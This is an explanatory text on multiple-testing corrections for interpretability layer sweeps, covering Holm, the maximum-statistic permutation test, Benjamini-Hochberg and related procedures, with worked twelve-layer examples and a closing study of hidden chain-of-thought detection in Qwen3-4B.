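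To get the Holm-adjusted values, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. If a product is lower than the adjusted value before it, the researcher uses the earlier value instead, so a layer with weaker evidence never gets a smaller adjusted p-value. The last layer therefore has an adjusted value of 1, although 0.85 × 1 is 0.85.

Holm's cutoff loosens with each layer it accepts, but the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. Suppose four of the twelve layers have real effects and eight have no effect. Every layer Holm accepted before its first false positive had a real effect, so it had accepted at most four. At least eight layers remained, so the cutoff was at most 0.05/8. A false positive can occur only if one of the eight layers with no effect has a p-value of 0.05/8 or less. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most 8 × 0.05/8,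 or 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of layers with no effect and any dependence between the layers.

Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, because its cutoffs start at α/m and only rise. The gain over Bonferroni is largest when many locations have strong effects, but Holm rejects nothing unless the smallest p-value meets the first cutoff. If that p-value had been 0.0042 instead of 0.0008, Holm would have stopped at the first step with no rejections.

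There is little reason to prefer Bonferroni over Holm for deciding which locations are significant. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses Holm for a family of eight tests, one for each combination of two tasks, two models and two kinds of control. Each one tests whether deleting a chosen direction from a model's activations harms performance more than deleting random directions at the same layer. All eight adjusted p-values are 0.02 or lower.

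### Why neighbouring layers give similar results

Both corrections use only the p-values, so they have to allow for the worst possible dependence between layers. Real layers are usually far from that worst case.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the activation at layer 10 is the token's starting list of numbers plus ten updates, and the activation at layer 11 is the same sum plus one more. These shared terms make the two activations correlated even if the updates are unrelated. If all updates were independent and of equal size, and the starting numbers were negligible, the correlation would be √(10/11), or 0.95, between layers 10 and 11, and 0.71 between layers 5 and 10. A probe at layer 11 therefore tends to get the same statements right as a probe at layer 10, including those that both get right by luck.

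In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured this similarity in 16 language models, using 10,000 passages of text. Their summary number ranges from 1, if all layers are identical, to the number of layers, if none resemble one another. Even if the layers' updates were unrelated, a 32-layer model would have a value of only 1.94. In models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the measured values ran from 1.15 to 2.30. Models with random weights gave similarly low values, so most of the effect comes from the architecture rather than from training.

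Treating such a model as having two layers and dividing 0.05 by two would be a mistake. Gahtan and colleagues warn that their number isn't a count of independent samples. The number also describes activations as a whole, while a probe tests for one property, which can appear or disappear between layers that are otherwise alike.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) shows that probe accuracy can change across the layers of image models in very different ways. For one class of image, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with depth. In another example, it reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then repeatedly jumped back up. Such uneven patterns were more common in ConvNeXt, one of the models studied.

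The similarity may also disappear if the researcher tests what each layer adds instead of the running sum. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that in some but not all language models, the contributions of adjacent layers tend to point in opposite directions through the first two-thirds of the network.

When the results are positively correlated, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the twelve layers in the example were four independent groups of three identical layers. Bonferroni would then hold the FWER to about 1.7%, and a looser cutoff of 0.0127 would hold it to 5%. But the researcher cannot know the grouping in advance and must estimate the dependence from the data.

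### The maximum-statistic test

A sweep contains a false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the layers with no real effect exceeds the cutoff. The maximum-statistic test therefore estimates how large the largest statistic in the whole sweep tends to be by chance, and compares each layer's statistic with that estimate. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young set out the method in 1993, and it has long been standard in brain imaging.

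For a probe scored on 50 statements at twelve layers, the steps are:

1. Compute the statistic, such as the probe's accuracy, at every layer using the real labels.
2. Shuffle the 50 labels once, and use the same shuffled labels to recompute the statistic at all twelve layers.
3. Keep only the largest of the twelve values. This completes one null draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
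5. For each layer, count the null draws whose largest value is at least as high as the layer's real statistic, and turn the count into an adjusted p-value.

If B is the number of null draws, M_b is the largest value in draw b, and T_i is the real statistic at layer i, the adjusted p-value is

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge T_i\}}{B + 1}$$

The researcher compares this p-value directly with 0.05, without multiplying it by twelve. The 1s in the formula count the real data as one of the possible arrangements, as in *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016). Without them, the p-value could be zero, which is not a valid p-value.

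The method is worthwhile because step 2 uses the same shuffled labels for every layer, which preserves the dependence between layers. If layers 10 and 11 give similar results with the real labels, they will also give similar results with any shuffled set, so the null draws contain the same dependence as the data. Shuffling separately for each layer would remove this dependence. If the probe was trained on any of the 50 statements, the researcher must also retrain it after every shuffle.

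For patching results, which have no labels to shuffle, the researcher can flip the signs of the effects for a random subset of prompt pairs, using the same flips at every layer. Robbani did this in a sweep of 32 layers.

Under the conditions given below, the maximum statistic gives strong control, meaning that the chance of any false positive is at most 5% even when some layers have real effects. Among the layers with no effect, the largest statistic in the real data is no more likely to rank in the top 5% than the largest from the same layers in any null draw. The test takes its maximum over all the layers, which can only raise the cutoff, so the 5% limit still holds.

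An example from Hemerik uses five car models to test which of ten properties, such as engine size or weight, correlate with fuel economy. Five values can be arranged in only 120 ways, so one can try them all. In 90% of the arrangements, the largest of the ten correlations, ignoring sign, was no higher than about 0.931. Two of the real correlations were higher, at 0.953 and 0.941, so both were significant at an FWER of 10%. Neither was significant under Bonferroni or Holm, because the smallest ordinary p-value was 2/120, and multiplying it by ten gives 0.17, which is above 0.10.

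Robbani's search for the best of 1,024 attention heads used the same method, with 2,000 shuffles of the group labels. The best head was significant for all six types of demographic group, with adjusted p-values from below 0.0005 to 0.0155. No head could have been significant under Bonferroni with the same shuffles, because the smallest unadjusted p-value that 2,000 shuffles can give is about 0.0005, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 0.51.

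The maximum-statistic test can also be run in rounds, like Holm's procedure. After finding some significant layers, the researcher removes them, takes the maxima over the remaining layers, and compares those layers with the new, lower cutoff. In the car example, the second round lowered the cutoff from 0.931 to 0.929 and found nothing more. In Hemerik's comparison of the two methods on a larger dataset, Holm's procedure finds 53 effects and the maximum-statistic test finds 74.

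Accuracy on 50 statements takes only a few distinct values, so the largest shuffled accuracy often ties with the real one. The usual formula counts every tie against the finding, which makes the test stricter than necessary. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) instead proposes drawing one random number, shared by all locations, to set the weight of ties. This keeps strong control and never increases an adjusted p-value, but two researchers with the same data can get different answers.

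None of these methods can show whether a layer computed a property or received it from an earlier layer. Higger (2026), in *GLOW*, applies the maximum statistic to nested regions of the brain and finds that a real effect also makes the larger regions around it significant. Similarly, if layer 9 writes a property into the residual stream, probes at layers 10, 11 and 12 may find it too. Those findings are not false positives, because the later layers do contain the information.

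### What the maximum-statistic test assumes

If the null hypothesis is true, the shuffled data must be as likely as the real data, a condition called exchangeability. For a probe, any other assignment of the 25 "true" and 25 "false" labels must have been just as likely in an empty layer. The researcher must therefore shuffle units of replication, such as whole prompts, and not the tokens inside them. For sign flips, an empty layer's effects must be equally likely to be positive or negative, so a few extreme effects in the same direction can be a problem.

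For strong control, the shuffles must also reproduce how the layers with no effect behave together when other layers have real effects. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) proves strong control under a condition of this kind, called subset pivotality. The condition is usually reasonable for shuffled labels, but it can fail if two layers carry information about truth only when combined.

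The statistics should also be comparable across layers. Suppose chance makes the patching effect vary three times as much at the last layer as at the other eleven. The maximum will then nearly always come from the last layer. To be significant in a one-sided test, another layer would need an effect of about 4.9 of its own standard deviations, compared with 2.6 if all twelve layers varied equally. The FWER stays below 5%, but the test misses real effects at the quieter layers.

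Dividing each layer's average effect by its standard error usually solves this. Another solution is to convert each statistic to a p-value, which has the same scale in every layer, and record the smallest one in each shuffle. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this option and notes that such p-values come in discrete steps. With few shuffles, many layers can tie for the smallest value, which again reduces power.

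### When the maximum statistic gains little

With independent tests, the maximum-statistic test is almost the same as Bonferroni. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, show that its cutoff for each test is then 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), known as the Šidák correction. For twelve layers that is 0.00427, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00417. The second p-value in the example, 0.0043, is above both cutoffs. Tests on separate models, each with its own prompts, would be close to independent.

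The gain grows slowly with the correlation. The table below shows roughly how the twelve p-values would change if they came from one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics and every pair of layers had the same correlation.

| Correlation between layers' statistics | Cutoff in the first round | Layers found in the first round | Layers found after all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00427 | 1 | 3 |
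| 0.5 | 0.0062 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 5 | 5 |

Holm also finds three layers, so the maximum-statistic test does no better in this example, where the correlation is 0.5. The maximum-statistic test is most useful for sweeps of the residual stream, where neighbouring layers can be correlated at 0.9 or more. For loosely related tests, Holm will often give the same result with much less computation.

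## Controlling the share of false positives: Benjamini-Hochberg

The FWER does not reflect how many correct findings a study has. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that a false positive does less damage among many correct findings. They proposed limiting the share of findings that are false positives instead, and their procedure (BH) is by far the most popular way to do so.

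### An average over many studies

The *false discovery proportion* of a study is the number of false positives, V, divided by the number of findings, R. It counts as 0 if there are no findings. Researchers cannot compute it, because they don't know which of their findings are false. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average of this proportion over imagined repetitions of the study:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

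The FDR never exceeds the FWER, and the two are equal when no layer has an effect. In that case every finding is false, so the proportion of false findings is 1 in each study that reports something and 0 in the rest. The average of that proportion is the chance of reporting anything, which is the FWER. If some layers have effects, a study with one false finding among ten counts as 1 toward the FWER but only 0.1 toward the FDR.

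Bonferroni, Holm and the maximum-statistic test therefore also limit the FDR. A procedure that limits the FDR is guaranteed to limit the FWER only when no layer has an effect, so it provides weak but not strong control of the FWER.

### The step-up procedure

BH has four steps, where q is the FDR the researcher will accept:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with iq/m.
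3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its cutoff.
4. Declare that location significant, along with every location that has a smaller p-value.

The table shows the results of applying BH with q = 0.05 to the same twelve layer p-values as before. It also gives the cutoffs of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY), a stricter version that allows any dependence between the tests.

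| Rank | p-value | BH cutoff | BH-adjusted p-value | BY cutoff | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0096 | 0.0013 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0.0083 | 0.0196 | 0.0027 | BH only |
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0125 | 0.0196 | 0.0040 | BH only |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0167 | 0.027 | 0.0054 | BH only |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0208 | 0.038 | 0.0067 | BH only |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.0250 | 0.048 | 0.0081 | BH only |
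| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0292 | 0.070 | 0.0094 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.0333 | 0.165 | 0.0107 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.0375 | 0.32 | 0.0121 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.0417 | 0.46 | 0.0134 | Neither |
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.0458 | 0.67 | 0.0148 | Neither |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.0500 | 0.85 | 0.0161 | Neither |

BH finds six layers, because the sixth p-value, 0.024, is just below its cutoff and no later p-value meets its cutoff. Unlike Holm, BH doesn't stop at the first p-value that misses its cutoff, so it would still have found all six if the smallest p-value had been 0.0042, just above the first cutoff of 0.00417.

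Benjamini and Hochberg also described the procedure more intuitively. If the researcher accepts every p-value up to 0.024, twelve empty layers would produce 12 × 0.024 = 0.29 false positives on average. The sweep has six findings at that cutoff, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.29/6, or 4.8%. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 adds a seventh finding but increases the estimate to 7.0%. BH accepts as many findings as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q.

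The estimates are also the adjusted p-values in the table, except at rank 2. The estimate there is 0.0258, but a researcher who accepts the layer at rank 3 also accepts the one at rank 2, so the adjusted p-value at rank 2 is the lower estimate from rank 3, 0.0196.

### Why the average stays below q

Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. If the tests are independent, BH guarantees that

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,q$$

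Benjamini and Hochberg proved this by induction on the number of tests. Hemerik presents a shorter proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If BH declares R findings, its final cutoff is t = Rq/m. The false discovery proportion V/R is therefore the same as (q/m) × (V/t).
2. For a cutoff fixed in advance, V/t averages m₀, because each of the m₀ empty layers has a p-value below t with probability t.
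3. BH chooses its cutoff after seeing the data, so step 2 isn't enough. Imagine lowering the cutoff gradually from 1. If eight of the empty layers' p-values lie below 0.5, each is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and on average four of them lie below 0.25. V/t is 8/0.5 = 16 at the first cutoff and averages 4/0.25 = 16 at the second.
4. V/t therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which mathematicians call a martingale. A gambler who decides when to stop using only the past cannot change the average outcome. BH stops lowering the cutoff when the estimated share of false positives reaches q, and that decision also uses only what the lowering has revealed so far.
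5. V/t starts at m₀ when the cutoff is 1, so it still averages m₀ when BH stops. Multiplying by q/m gives the bound.

With eight empty layers out of twelve, the FDR is 3.3% rather than 5%. This result holds whatever the p-values of the layers with real effects are, and however they depend on one another, provided the empty layers' p-values are independent of each other and of the p-values of the layers with real effects.

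### Does BH need independent tests?

Independent tests are sufficient for BH's bound on the false discovery rate to hold, but not necessary. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved the same bound for tests with a particular kind of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). Many papers nevertheless state that BH requires independent tests. For example, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used BH in a study of neuron groups, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, and wrote that it "relies on all experiments being independent".

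PRDS concerns outcomes of the whole sweep that higher scores could never undo, such as "at least three layers score above 60%". It requires that the probability of every such outcome never falls as the score of any one empty layer rises. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, this holds if no empty layer is negatively correlated with any other layer.

A sweep that tests whether residual-stream probes beat chance nearly meets this condition, because neighbouring probes use the same prompts and similar activations. The condition is less plausible for tests of what each layer adds, because the contributions of adjacent layers point in opposite directions in some models.

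PRDS is harder to justify for two-sided tests. Suppose a patch can raise or lower the model's preference for an answer, and the measured effects at two layers are positively correlated. A small p-value at the first layer may come from a measured effect far above or far below zero. If the second layer has a real positive effect, an upward fluctuation in its measured effect makes its p-value smaller, and a downward one makes it larger. Positive correlation between the measured effects therefore doesn't guarantee PRDS for the p-values.

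BH can fail to control the FDR for correlated two-sided normal tests, although statisticians believed for about twenty years that it always did. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, showed this with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the example, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one random influence affects all the tests. Certain values of this influence make the real effects look larger, so more of them pass and BH's cutoff loosens. The same values push the results of the true nulls away from zero. With q = 0.01 and enough tests, the FDR exceeds 0.0104.

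Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the excess can be larger. At q = 0.05, the worst-case FDR is at least 0.063 for two-sided tests. For one-sided tests it is at least 0.081, in a construction where the true nulls are negatively correlated with the real effects. Both figures come from models tuned to raise BH's FDR, with very large numbers of tests. More ordinary correlations seem harmless. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, simulated 200 equally correlated tests with correlations from 0 to 0.9, and BH's FDR stayed below 0.05 in every setting, for both one-sided and two-sided tests.

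### Allowing any dependence

If nothing is known about how the p-values depend on each other, the FDR can be several times q. This could happen with twelve empty layers, where the BH cutoffs are spaced 0.05/12 apart, if small p-values always came in groups just large enough to pass: one below the first cutoff, or two between the first and second, or three between the second and third, and so on.

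Each of the twelve p-values falls into a given gap with probability 0.05/12, so each gap contains 0.05 p-values on average. If the p-values in the k-th gap always come in groups of k, such a group appears in 0.05/k of studies. Adding up the gaps gives the share of studies with a false positive:

$$0.05 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{12}\right) = 0.155$$

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that, under any dependence between the tests, BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below q times this sum. Their procedure therefore divides q by the sum before running BH. The divisor is 3.10 for twelve layers, 4.06 for 32 and 7.51 for 1,024 heads. They call the worst-case dependence "quite bizarre". *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) describes the procedure as often overly conservative, with a substantial loss of power.

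In the example, BY finds only one layer, while Holm finds three. Neither method assumes anything about dependence, and Holm limits the FWER as well as the FDR. With twelve layers, BY's cutoffs are higher than Holm's only from the fifth rank to the eighth, so a researcher who expects few findings from a small sweep has little reason to use BY.

No one yet knows whether the FDR for normally distributed test statistics can keep growing with the number of tests. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proves that it cannot if the tests have an order and their correlations fall fast enough with distance. Layers have a natural order, but the heads in a layer and the features in a dictionary do not. For 32 layers the result matters little, because even without it the FDR can never exceed 4.06 times the target level.

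### What strong correlation does to BH

With the right kind of positive dependence, BH keeps the average share of false positives at or below q, but results can vary widely between studies. If twelve empty layers were exact copies, BH would accept all twelve in 5% of studies and none in the rest, whereas Bonferroni would accept them in only 0.4%. If the twelve layers formed four independent groups of three copies, BH would still accept something in 5% of studies, and the false positives would come in threes.

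Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, found the same pattern in biological data. Using measurements of about 65 substances in urine, they randomly split the samples into two groups 10,000 times and used BH to look for differences each time. About 96% of the splits gave no findings, consistent with BH's guarantee. In some of the others, about 85% of the substances appeared to differ between the groups. BY made these large sets of false positives rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them.

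A researcher who finds six neighbouring layers significant with BH therefore cannot argue that six findings are too many to be due to chance. Kanduri and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the significant features correlate with one another, and repeating the analysis on shuffled labels to see how often chance produces as many findings. In a layer study, the researcher can reuse the shuffles from a maximum-statistic test, convert each shuffled sweep to p-values, apply BH, and count the significant layers. If 4% of the shuffled sweeps have six or more significant layers, six findings are weaker evidence than they seem.

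### Closed testing for the FDR

Newer work aims to get more findings from the same guarantee. It builds on closed testing, a general method for controlling the FWER. In closed testing, the researcher takes every possible group of layers and tests the hypothesis that no layer in the group has an effect. Layer 14 is significant only if this hypothesis is rejected for every group that contains it. Holm's procedure is a shortcut for one version of closed testing.

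*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) extended the idea to the FDR, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) applied it to many existing procedures. The extension replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 is strong evidence against it. The researcher computes an e-value for every group S of layers and may report a set of findings R if, for every group,

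$$e_S \ge \frac{1}{q} \times \frac{\text{number of findings in } R \text{ that belong to } S}{\text{number of findings in } R}$$

One of these groups is exactly the set of layers with no effect, although nobody knows which group it is. For that group, the fraction on the right is the false discovery proportion. The group's e-value averages at most 1, so the false discovery proportion averages at most q.

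Goeman used this principle to construct *closed BH*, which never finds fewer effects than BH and is valid under PRDS. It finds more when some p-values are far below their cutoffs. In a well-known dataset with 34 tests, it finds 12 effects at q = 0.05, where BH finds 11, and 15 at q = 0.1, where BH finds 12. On the twelve layer p-values, it finds the same six as BH. Goeman also proved that the gain is tiny at best when the number of findings is below the square root of the number of tests. For 32 layers that means five or fewer findings, which will often be the case in small studies.

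### When there are only one or two findings

With forty findings and an FDR of 5%, a reader might reasonably expect about two to be false, unless the tests are strongly correlated. A reader can infer little from the FDR about a single study with one or two findings, because the FDR is an average over many studies. The false discovery proportion in such a study can never be 5%, since it can only be 0 or 1 with one finding, and 0, 1/2 or 1 with two.

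The average also includes studies that found nothing, each of which counts as 0. Suppose one of twelve independent layers has a real effect. BH's FDR at q = 0.05 is then 11/12 of 5%, or 4.6%. If the sample is so small that only 20% of such studies find anything, the average false discovery proportion among those that do is 4.6%/0.20, or 23%. Readers mostly see studies with findings, so 23% is the relevant figure for them.

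Benjamini and Hochberg recognised this problem and explained why no procedure can solve it completely. If no layer has an effect, every reported effect is a false positive, so the proportion is 1 in any study that reports one, whatever the cutoff. A procedure could prevent this only by never reporting anything in those studies.

Controlling the FDR at q loosely limits the chance of a high false discovery proportion. The chance that this proportion is γ or higher is at most q/γ, since otherwise those studies alone would push the average above q. At q = 0.05, at most 10% of studies can have false discoveries make up half or more of their findings.

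When BH yields only one finding, its p-value must be no larger than q/m, which is Bonferroni's cutoff when q = α. The researcher can therefore report it as significant under Bonferroni, which gives readers a stronger guarantee. When BH yields two findings, both may miss that cutoff. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.006 in a sweep of twelve would pass BH but fail both Bonferroni and Holm.

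### How easy positives loosen the cutoff

BH's cutoff depends on how many other tests pass, so a researcher can make a weak result significant by adding tests that are sure to pass. Suppose the researcher adds twenty layers to the twelve in the table, all with p-values close to zero. The family now has 32 tests, and the layer with a p-value of 0.041 moves from rank 7 to rank 27. Its cutoff rises from 0.029 to 27 × 0.05/32 = 0.042, so it passes even though its p-value hasn't changed.

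The guarantee covers the full list of 27 findings, but not the seven from the original twelve on their own. If none of the twelve had an effect and the tests were independent, the FDR for the whole family would be only 1.9%. But the chance of at least one false positive among the twelve would be 33%, compared with 5% if the researcher had tested them alone. An abstract that mentions only the uncertain layers would therefore mislead readers about how reliable those results are. Goeman warns for a similar reason that an FDR-adjusted p-value isn't a property of one hypothesis. In this example, adding the easy layers lowers one hypothesis's adjusted value from 0.070 to 0.049.

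The correction has little effect when almost every test passes. In Marín's largest model, where 39 of 41 layers passed, BH's cutoff at q = 0.05 would be 0.048.

Which p-values are corrected together can change which ones pass, as a study by Hod and colleagues shows. They tested whether groups of neurons chosen by a clustering algorithm were more specialised than random groups, and they corrected 80 p-values together, 20 for each of four measures. The cutoff was 40 × 0.05/80 = 0.025 because 40 tests passed, some with p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰. One of the measures was how confidently the network classified an image optimised to excite the group. Four of its 20 tests passed, with p-values from 0.013 to 0.025. If those 20 had been corrected as a separate family, none would have passed, because the cutoff for the fourth-smallest p-value would have been 0.01.

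A researcher can avoid the problem by putting tests that are almost certain to succeed, such as positive controls, in a separate family. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it at the same level overall, if the families are large and each contains some real effects. A family of twelve layers, possibly with no real effects in any of them, does not meet those conditions, so the researcher should claim FDR control only within that family. The researcher also has to fix the split before seeing the results.

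## Choosing between the two error rates

In the twelve-layer example, Holm found three layers and BH found six. Both methods worked as intended, so the choice of which result to report depends on what someone will do with the layers.

### One layer or a list of candidates

Suppose a paper reports that layer 14 stores whether a statement is true, and another team builds a lie detector that reads layer 14. If the layer was a false positive, the detector fails, even if the paper was right about five other layers. Benjamini and Hochberg gave a similar medical example, where several new treatments are compared with a standard one and doctors will adopt one of those that pass. They considered it important to control the FWER there, because a single false positive can make the conclusion wrong.

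Suppose a researcher sweeps 1,024 heads and plans to patch each candidate again on new prompts. If the sweep yields 40 candidates at an FDR of 10%, about four of the new experiments will be wasted. A stricter correction would avoid those four but would also drop real heads that nobody would then retest. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended the FDR for this kind of screening, and also for findings that together support one overall conclusion. An example is "Truth is readable in most of the middle layers", which would still hold if the result for one layer in twelve were wrong.

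The acceptable share of false leads depends on how much harm they do. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, derive a limit for each individual finding. If a false lead does ω times as much harm as a real finding does good, a finding deserves a follow-up only if its own probability of being false is at most 1/(1 + ω). With ω = 4, the limit is 20%. A list of ten findings with two false ones would then only break even, because the two false ones would do as much harm as the eight real ones do good. The researcher should therefore set q well below 20%.

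One study can make both kinds of claim. The researcher can use Holm for any layer named in the abstract and BH for a list of candidates in the appendix, and print both adjusted p-values for every layer. The researcher should decide this before seeing the results. Someone who uses Holm if any layer is significant under it, and otherwise puts the top layer from BH in the abstract, no longer controls the FWER for the abstract's claim.

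### Does exploratory work call for the FDR?

A common rule is to control the FDR in exploratory work and the FWER in confirmatory work. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends the FDR for genetics and brain imaging, where researchers pick candidates from a large set and then test them more rigorously. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 work on assessing medical AI, recommends the FDR for large exploratory studies and the FWER where errors are severe, as in clinical trials. Most layer sweeps are exploratory, so this rule would favour BH for them.

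Goeman and Solari (2011) argue in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* that the FDR suits exploration less well than people assume. They agree that exploratory methods can tolerate some false positives, because later experiments should catch them. But researchers also choose which findings to keep after seeing the data. They may notice a common theme in the results ranked second, third and fourth, and drop the one ranked first. BH's guarantee covers only the complete list, and the FDR among the chosen findings can be higher. In a layer study, this could happen if a researcher kept only the late layers because they fit a story about how the model prepares its answer. Holm's method avoids this problem, since removing layers from a list with no false positives cannot create one.

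Even if no one selects among the findings afterward, those nearest the cutoff are less reliable than the list as a whole. In the twelve-layer example, accepting the sixth layer means raising the cutoff from 0.016 to 0.024. If all twelve layers were empty, this would add 12 × 0.008 = 0.096 false positives on average. Since the higher cutoff adds one finding, the estimated chance that this finding is false is about 10%, twice the 4.8% estimated for the whole list. This estimate is rough because it depends on the gap between just two p-values.

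Soloff and colleagues found much larger differences when they adapted a simulation from Benjamini and Hochberg's paper. In some settings with q = 0.05, BH's last finding, the one with the largest p-value, was false more than 30% of the time. With q = 0.2, it was false more than half the time in a simulation of 64 tests, a quarter of which had real effects. They propose a procedure to limit the chance that the last finding is false. With a 5% limit, the procedure would keep four of BH's six layers. However, it assumes independent tests, and its error rate exceeded the target when they simulated correlated ones.

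Correlation also makes the choice between the two error rates matter more. Kanduri and colleagues compared ten corrections on about 160 simulated datasets with strongly correlated measurements, where 1–2% of the measurements had real effects. BH and two of its variants found the most real effects but sometimes produced very many false positives. Bonferroni and Holm consistently produced few false positives but found the fewest real effects. About 60 of the datasets were included because BH had produced many false positives in them, so the comparison doesn't show how often BH goes wrong.

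Goeman and Solari themselves propose that the researcher choose any set of layers and then use closed testing to calculate how many of them could be false. Suppose neither layer 20 nor layer 21 is significant alone, but the test rejects the hypothesis that neither has an effect, and also rejects the corresponding hypothesis for every larger group that contains both. The researcher can then say with 95% confidence that at least one of the two layers has a real effect. All such statements are true at once in at least 95% of studies, so the researcher can compare many sets before choosing one. In the twelve-layer example, a version based on Holm's procedure shows with 95% confidence that at least three of BH's six layers have real effects. It does not support that claim for the fourth, fifth or sixth layer individually.

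This approach requires the researcher to list all the hypotheses beforehand, which is easy for 32 layers but can't be done for prompts improvised along the way. Some newer FDR methods also allow choices after the fact. Those in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* let a researcher switch from the FDR to the FWER if the set of findings is small enough. This work adds little to BH, because Goeman notes that closed BH allows a choice only between sets of the same size. A researcher who has used closed BH therefore cannot go back to BH's shorter list.

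The rule about exploratory work is therefore sound when researchers retest the whole list on new data before anyone relies on it. If they will retest only their favourites, an FWER correction or Goeman and Solari's bounds are safer. If nobody will retest anything, calling the study exploratory does not make its false positives less harmful.

### How much power BH gains

Benjamini and Hochberg used simulations to measure how much power BH gains over Bonferroni and over Hochberg's 1988 method, which uses Holm's cutoffs but starts from the largest p-value. All three methods used a level of 5%. They simulated families of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 independent tests, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Each test checked whether a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1 had a mean of zero. The null hypothesis was true for 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the tests. The real effects came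 in four evenly spaced sizes, up to a maximum of 5 or 10 standard deviations, with more small effects, more large ones or equal numbers of each size.

BH found more of the real effects than Bonferroni did in every setting. When all 32 tests were of real effects, BH found 65% of them and Bonferroni found 42%. When two of the four tests were of real effects, BH found 70% and Bonferroni found 62%. BH's advantage grew with the number of tests and with the number of real effects. Hochberg's method improved on Bonferroni by much less than BH did.

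In the setting with 32 real effects, power calculated directly from the stated design is 70% for BH and 49% for Bonferroni. These figures are somewhat higher than the published ones, but the gap is similar. Medium-sized effects gain the most from BH. It detects an effect of 2.5 standard deviations about 65% of the time, compared with about 25% for Bonferroni. At 5 standard deviations, Bonferroni already detects 97% of effects.

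False positives are also impossible in this setting because every effect is real, so a researcher who knew this would not need a correction. Testing without one would find 73% of the effects, more than BH does. BH comes close to that figure because its cutoff rises toward 0.05 as more tests pass, but a researcher who doesn't know that every layer has an effect cannot count on the same gain.

In the power comparison, at least 25% of the effects tested were always real, but a layer sweep may have only one real effect among 32 layers. A lone BH finding always meets Bonferroni's cutoff too, so in such a sweep BH can find the real layer when Bonferroni misses it only by also declaring at least one empty layer significant. If the layers are independent and the real effect is three standard errors, both methods detect it about 44% of the time, and BH's lead is less than one percentage point.

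### A study where both corrections agree

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two versions of the language model Qwen3-4B behave as if they are reasoning when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Each version answered the same questions under three prompts: one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one asking for the answer alone, and a neutral one. The score is positive if the model's behaviour with the neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour with the step-by-step prompt than to its behaviour with the answer-only prompt.

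The score combines six measures. Five come from the model's output, such as how certain the model is about each next token and whether rewording the question changes its answer. The sixth measures how the answer changes when the researchers set activations at layer 18 to zero during influential reasoning steps. This measure was undefined in about 60% of cases and non-zero in at most 6%, and removing it changed the results only modestly. The study is therefore mainly about behaviour, but its corrections work as they would in a layer sweep.

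Singh and colleagues tested two models on four sets of questions with two software systems, which made 16 combinations of 50 questions each. Seven scores were significant without correction, and the same six remained significant with either Holm or BH. The sixth-smallest p-value was about 0.001 and the seventh was 0.046. At the seventh rank, Holm's cutoff is 0.005 and BH's is 0.022, so the two methods would have disagreed only if the seventh p-value had fallen between those cutoffs.

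The result that lost significance came from a negative control, in which one model answered simple arithmetic questions that shouldn't need several steps of reasoning. The p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.46 with Holm and 0.105 with BH, although the measured score stayed the same. The correction helped the researchers, who wanted the control to show no effect.

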